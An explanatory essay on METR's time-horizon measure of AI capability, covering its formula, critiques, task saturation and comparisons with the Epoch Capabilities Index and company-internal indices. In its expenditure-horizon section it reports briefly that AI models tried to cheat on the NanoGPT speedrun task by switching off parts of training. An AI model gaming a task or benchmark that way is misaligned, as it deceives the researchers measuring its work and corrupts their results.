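METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Unlike Modis's milestones, this measure doesn't require anyone to judge which inventions were historic. METR's estimates of the horizon have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in recent years. But the estimates are mostly based on tidy software tasks, and those for the best systems of 2026 are very uncertain.

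### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR later enlarged the set of tasks to 228. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and 5 are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. The longest take people more than 20 hours. The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

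1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. If nobody has produced a usable time, METR uses an estimate.
2. Each AI system attempts each task several times, typically six or eight. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and people check suspicious passes for cheating.
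3. For each system, METR fits a curve of the success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time and h is the system's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely.

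This logistic curve plots success rate against task length, not against time. Its ceiling is a success rate of 100%, so its shape isn't evidence about whether AI progress will level off.

METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 16 versions of one problem together count as much as four unrelated tasks. It gets a confidence interval by repeating the fit on random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts.

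### What a 12-hour horizon implies

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (720 minutes) and a slope of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore

720 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 720 × 0.099 = 71 minutes

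The same curve implies that it would complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The slope matters a great deal at high success rates, as a comparison with an imaginary system that has the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1 shows:

| Required success rate | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 3 hours |
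| 90% | 18 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

The lower rows show what the formula implies, and METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates.

An AI system is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for 12 hours. A system also couldn't reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems, because METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces.

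A 50% success rate also largely reflects consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all attempts were independent, METR's curves would imply that repeated attempts at the same task agree completely about 60% of the time. In the data, they agree 83% of the time. So trying again often won't help, but a user who learns which tasks a system can handle may succeed much more than half the time.

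### How fast has the horizon grown?

METR's results cover a huge range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of these figures:

| System | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
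| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The March 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months for the period since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with the current 228 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The long-run doubling time didn't change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for systems from before 2023. For later periods, the new tasks gave faster growth:

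| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Under the new version, the doubling time since 2023 is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate about 26% higher, not 20% higher as METR's description of progress as "20% more rapid" implies.

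When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the measured growth rate rose for AI systems that had already been released. The new tasks lowered the estimated length of tasks that two versions of GPT-4 can complete by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Between the first of those GPT-4 versions and GPT-5, the length doubles about every six months on the old tasks and about every five on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks, even when the method and many of the tasks stay the same.

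In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The system was at or beyond that limit, so it's safer to read its result as a lower bound.

METR has since built a newer version with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented the results on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is inside the range of 107 to 161 days that METR had given for growth since 2023. (Faisal gives the original chart's doubling time as about four months, as does Newsroom America's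 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the 2025 paper's figure was seven.)

This is faster than at least one well-placed forecaster expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given a little under 20 hours. A working week is around 40 hours, although the November figure comes from a different set of tasks.

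### Is each doubling an equal step?

Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily make a system twice as capable, and each doubling may not be an equal gain, even though human time is on a ratio scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has an interval scale, with equal steps, for AI capability, so we can't tell whether a new system was a big leap or a small step.

METR's curve quietly assumes an answer. Its formula depends on the logarithm of t, so going from 3 to 30 minutes makes a task harder by exactly as much as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log t with a flexible function that can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others:

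log(p / (1 − p)) = a − β · f(log t)

Here a is the AI system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. All the systems share the same f and slope. In a second version, each task also has its own difficulty, because tasks of the same length can differ, and tasks from the same family tend to resemble each other.

The fitted f rises nearly in a straight line over most of the range, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks in METR's collection are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

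Suppose, for example, that each doubling of human time normally adds one point of difficulty, but going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a point in total. A system with a 2-minute horizon that gains half a point of ability would then reach a 30-minute horizon, which is almost four doublings. The same gain would take a system with a two-hour horizon only to about 2 hours 50 minutes.

To check whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Both of their models were more accurate than METR's shared-slope version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for it comes mainly from pooling the systems. The three methods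 give nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential rise. None of the models uses release dates, so the upward trend comes from the data, not an assumption about growth. They also found that their rescaled ability scores almost exactly reproduce METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of the task lengths on its axis. Because METR forces a straight line through the flat stretch, its estimates jump less there than the actual 50% point does.

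If that is right, the exponential rise in METR's chart corresponds to a roughly linear rise in ability. The linear version comes closer to the equal steps Lewis asked for, at least for METR's tasks and under Nguyen and Fithian's model.

The flat stretch also makes it risky to extend the chart. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take weeks or months. If there is another flat stretch above 30 hours, the horizon could rise quickly without any unusual gain in ability, while a steep stretch would make the horizon stall.

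### Is a 50% success rate too low?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims made for current AI, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI, and that a chart of 50% success doesn't measure it. He also points out that Claude Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level, which left plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%.

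METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, and that it expects the same at higher levels. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to measure accurately how long humans take, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. For example, if a mistake in the scoring program makes two tasks in every hundred impossible, no system can succeed 99% of the time.

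Marcus is clearly right about the level. For many jobs, a tool that is 80% reliable on one-hour tasks isn't good enough to use without checking its work, and calling it a 12-hour system can mislead. His objection is weaker as an argument about the growth rate. If β is the same for every system, the formula makes the 80%, 95% and 99% horizons fixed fractions of the 50% horizon, so they must all double at the same rate.

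There is some evidence for a common slope. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by METR's Alexander Barry, compares ways of fitting the data. The version with one slope for all systems best predicted success on families of tasks left out of the fit. This supports METR's expectation within the range of the data, but it is weak evidence about 99% reliability, because rare failures on easy tasks may have causes other than length.

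Marcus's advice to look at the 80% level also doesn't make recent progress look slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was a little over one hour, so it more than tripled between the two, while METR could say only that the 50% horizon had risen from 12 hours to at least 16.

### Too few long tasks

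To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and others that it can't. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that AI systems couldn't do. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and none longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged collection "nearly saturated".

The shortage affects the upper end of the estimate most. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the system solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. The 12-hour estimate can't show whether progress had sped up that winter, because the lower end of the interval is close to the previous Claude model's result. David Rein, a researcher at METR, also stressed that the measurement is extremely noisy.

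A few tasks can change the result substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so Barry recalculated the 50% horizons without them. Most systems' horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop came from removing the RE-Bench problems, including one that Claude Opus 4.6 always solved and the previous model never had. Training on public answers could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also did well on other problems of the same type. Barry's explanation is that the measure is noisy because it relies on a small number of tasks.

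Adding more long tasks can make the estimates more precise. When METR doubled the number of long tasks, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But somebody has to spend days on each long task to find out how long it takes. Faisal reports that the human completion times in the November 2026 version are mostly estimates.

### How long would a person take?

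Estimated times were already common in the earlier data. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human timing. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin raises the related objection that METR's results depend on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its researchers' own peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It adds that these testers lack the background knowledge of someone who works on a project every day, so they probably take longer than an expert would in an ordinary job.

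Some of these errors change the level of the curve but not its growth rate. If every human time in the collection were twice its true value, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would not change. The same is true if the testers are unusually slow or fast, as long as they are slow or fast by the same factor on short and long tasks.

Random errors are more of a problem. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of the true value, and that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but many long tasks have no times to average. The tasks rated longest are also likely to be rated so partly because someone overestimated them. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest systems but mostly doesn't affect older ones, so it can make growth look faster than it is.

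Barry tried to remove the effect by adding random errors to the task lengths and fitting the curve again, 200 times for each amount of added error. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 tended to rise as the errors grew. Extending that relationship back to zero error gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than METR's figure. This correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates to a level of accuracy that nobody has observed. Barry couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

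A simpler check treated every task longer than eight hours as if it took exactly eight. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. So a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't explain the high scores.

METR also introduces an error in the other direction by averaging only the times of people who succeeded. Those who failed or gave up would probably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes some tasks look shorter than they are. Barry hadn't yet corrected for this.

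A large overestimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would make little difference to the trend over three years. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 180-fold in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 40% lower, the rise is 108-fold and the doubling time is 5.2 months. An error of this size does matter a lot when comparing two models released a few months apart.

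### Sensitivity to the model

A mistake by METR shows how much the fitting method matters. Until March 2026, its program included a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow. For strong systems, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

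Barry also found that, in the corrected version, a system's 50% horizon can fall when its record improves. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures unless its slope is shallow, so a few of them can flatten the whole curve. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

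Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The shared-slope version, which made the best predictions, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours. Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's confidence intervals, but an interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours is easy to stay within. Most also lowered the 50% horizon, which suggests that 12 hours was probably too high.

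The estimates also depend on the software around the AI model. METR runs each model inside a program that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. When METR switched to a different program in 2026 and tested it on the original tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164 and the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. These changes were small compared with the intervals around the estimates, and only some were statistically significant. Marcus thinks that much recent progress comes from such tools rather than from larger models. The source of the progress matters for predicting whether larger models will keep improving, but users benefit from a longer horizon either way.

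### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are too unlike real software engineering, and METR concedes much of this. Programs score the results, so the tasks have clear right answers. None of them involves working or competing with anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Real projects often have all these difficulties, along with customers who change their minds.

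METR found that AI systems did worse on the messier tasks in its original collection. In later research, they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between types of work.

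This could affect the growth rate as well as the level. Developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and gets a reward for success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can on METR's tasks. Systems may therefore improve faster on those tasks than on work that is hard to check. Early evidence suggests that they succeed less often on companies' own projects than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

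Witkin's further claim, that it is hard to say what of substance METR's results show at all, is too strong. Nguyen and Fithian found that across METR's collection, the time people take is a good predictor of which tasks AI systems will fail, though it works poorly for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. A measure that predicts success on new software tasks is useful, provided that people don't use it to predict success at running a company. But when METR tried the method on questions about videos, how long people took had little to do with whether AI systems succeeded.

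METR's November 2026 update includes some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI systems had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

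Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every system had been clearly below it. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and grades such as "borderline" can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

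## Do other measures of AI capability show the same trend?

Like METR's task lengths, most other measures show that AI has improved quickly. Several show progress speeding up around 2024, but their trends since then differ. Scores that combine many tests have risen in a fairly straight line, which is compatible with exponential growth in task length. Company records of real work also show rapid improvement, but from a much lower level.

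### Percentage scores

Most tests of AI systems, known as benchmarks, measure the percentage of questions that a system gets right. A percentage can't go above 100, so even if systems improve steadily, their scores eventually level off, forming an S-curve. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives a system the code and data behind a published study and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. After that, scores can barely rise, even if AI improves faster than ever.

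Researchers can partly correct for this by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% are equal steps apart. But once two systems both answer every valid question correctly, no formula can show from their scores which is better.

Guessing causes the opposite problem, because a system that knows nothing gets 25% on a test with four choices per question. For one benchmark, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects both ends:

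corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest possible score − guessing rate)

With a guessing rate of 25% and a highest possible score of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

### When a sudden jump comes from the scoring rule

The scoring rule can also make gradual progress look sudden. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models had "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

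Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵, which rises from 3% to 17% to 59% as p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. On a small test, a model with p = 50% might get no answers right, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in better models.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models, giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct choice first.

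Later work showed that scoring rules don't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even under gradual scoring rules.

All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for some tasks, such as reporting a bank balance, where every digit must be correct. On these tasks, usefulness can jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. But a jump on such a test is poor evidence that AI progress has accelerated.

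### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the ceiling of any single test by combining many. Epoch AI uses at least four benchmark scores for each AI model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. It combines them by item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. The basic formula is

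expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When θ equals b, the expected score is 50%.

This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose a is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, so its capability is two points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore four points more difficult than the easy one. If the latest model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability is four points above the old model's.

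In practice, *a* differs between benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates all the numbers together. The chain also depends on the models in the middle. For example, if the newer model's training data had included the answers to the hard benchmark, the gap between the two benchmarks would look too small.

The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the formula predicts the same benchmark scores. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving a also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI is therefore at best an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, so a percentage growth rate for it would be meaningless.

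The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. In autumn 2026, a different composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, switched to tests with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, though the models hadn't changed.

### A straight line and an exponential can both be right

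According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has been rising in a straight line, by about 14 points a year. METR's chart of task lengths rises exponentially. These sound like rival descriptions, but the two formulas are nearly the same. METR's chance of success on a task of length t, for a system with a 50% time horizon of h, is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the ECI formula with ln h as the capability, ln t as the difficulty and β as the steepness. If the capability score rises by the same number of points each year, h grows by the same percentage each year.

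Nguyen and Fithian compare METR's method to the Lexile system, which ties reading ability to the difficulty of texts. METR ties AI ability to the time humans take to do a task, which makes its results easier to interpret. Epoch AI doesn't use an external unit like this, so it can combine many more kinds of test, but a 10-point gain on its scale has no everyday meaning.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR tested. A rise of 14 points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The match is this close partly by luck, and it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's results. But it does show that the same models can produce a linear trend on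 the ECI and an exponential trend in METR's time horizons.

### Testing for a change of slope

ECI scores can show whether progress has sped up, even though "exponential" has no meaning on the ECI itself. Epoch AI found that scores rose by 8 points a year before April 2024 and by 15 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, and this ratio doesn't depend on the zero or unit Epoch AI chooses for the scale. However, Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

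Epoch AI also found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. If the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon measured exactly the same thing, the two speed-ups would be the same size. Noise could explain the difference, as could uneven steps on either scale, since a stretch where points are easier to gain would look like an acceleration.

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more careful test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined mathematics score, and a score from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months.

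The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

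### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also measure models that they haven't released. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR adds that it wouldn't be surprising if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

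The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* (hugobowne) says it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, but Anthropic can compare how fast its own index rose before and after a given date. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), whereas Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased models.

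METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but says this share is very uncertain. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their objection mainly concerns the cause of the acceleration and doesn't rule out a steeper slope.

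The slope also has weaknesses. METR notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

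Other figures from inside Anthropic are harder to interpret. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated such answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers were therefore more than twice as productive, if each line was worth as much as before. His estimate is lower than eight times because coding is only part of their job.

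A single index can also hide progress in one skill. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal model that was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, about a month of progress. But on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Its in-house version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, but the different tests and dates could explain a gap this small.

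Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Another main finding is that AI is automating some parts of the work, but humans remain involved.

These results can all be right. A company that starts behind can double its own pace while the best score in the industry rises steadily, and companies may use AI in their research to different degrees.

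### How much is an AI's work worth?

METR has also tried measuring AI research in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person only below that budget. Agents often find cheap gains quickly but run out of good ideas.

METR estimated how much work goes into progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each advance. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

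Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. With $3,300, a person would have improved the record by about 1.3%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it ended.

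METR estimates that the human effort behind the speedrun cost about $250,000 in total. But a 33-fold speed-up is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. The total and the cost per gain can both be right only if the early gains cost much less than the later ones. If so, the agents faced a harder problem than the people who started the contest.

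Dollars are on a ratio scale, but one contest can't establish a general trend, and no doubling time can describe growth from zero. METR also didn't test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, or people working with AI.

Spending on AI is easier to track, but it measures demand rather than capability. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher used about $50 worth of coding agents a day in April. By October, the figure had reached $2,400 at list prices, according to OpenAI. It doubled about every month, far faster than capability could plausibly have grown. Revenue has a similar problem. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes an apparent acceleration in the industry's revenue to Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

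### Does real work follow the benchmark trend?

Naam argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time (their 80% horizon) is only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting ECI scores into task lengths gives figures 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

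He has a strong case about the level. Part of the gap comes from how researchers define human time, because an expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even after dividing by ten, a gap of three- or fourfold remains. But a constant gap doesn't change the growth rate, and Google has published data for only one period. Naam's claim about slow growth therefore rests on OpenAI's figures:

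| Human time needed | Agents' success rate, March 2026 | Agents' success rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these success rates into time horizons. Both versions of the calculation use the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. One version lets the steepness β differ between March and October, and the other uses the same β, about 0.83, for both months.

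| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, β differs | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, β differs | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, same β | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, same β | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

At 50% success, the growth is close to METR's benchmark trend in either version. At 80%, it could be several times slower or just as fast. Four success rates are too few to decide between the versions, especially since none is above 46%, which makes both 80% horizons extrapolations. Naam's conclusion that real work lags further behind the benchmarks over time may be right, but these figures don't establish it.

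An 80% horizon is also especially sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If more than 20% of researchers' requests were ambiguous or impossible, agents could never reach 80% success, even on the shortest tasks. Naam raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, but the size of that correction is uncertain.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If they moved to one monitoring job for every four coding jobs, it would fall to 36%, even though the agents had not become worse at either. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The success rate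 would understate progress if they began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they got better at choosing tasks that suit the agents.

Human help also makes the results harder to interpret. In data for the six months to July, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out uncertain cases. A company could measure growth in capability on real work by giving each new model the same sample of researchers' requests.

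| Measure | Scale type | Observed trend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage score on one benchmark | Ratio for questions passed, only an order for ability | S-curve | Can't register progress near the ceiling |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Interval, if its formula holds | About 8 points a year before April 2024, about 15 after | Choice of benchmarks, mostly with checkable answers |
| Anthropic's internal index | Interval, if its formula holds | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Private tests and redacted evidence |
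| Expenditure horizon | Ratio, in dollars | $0 to $3,300, too few results for a trend | One contest, with AI working alone |
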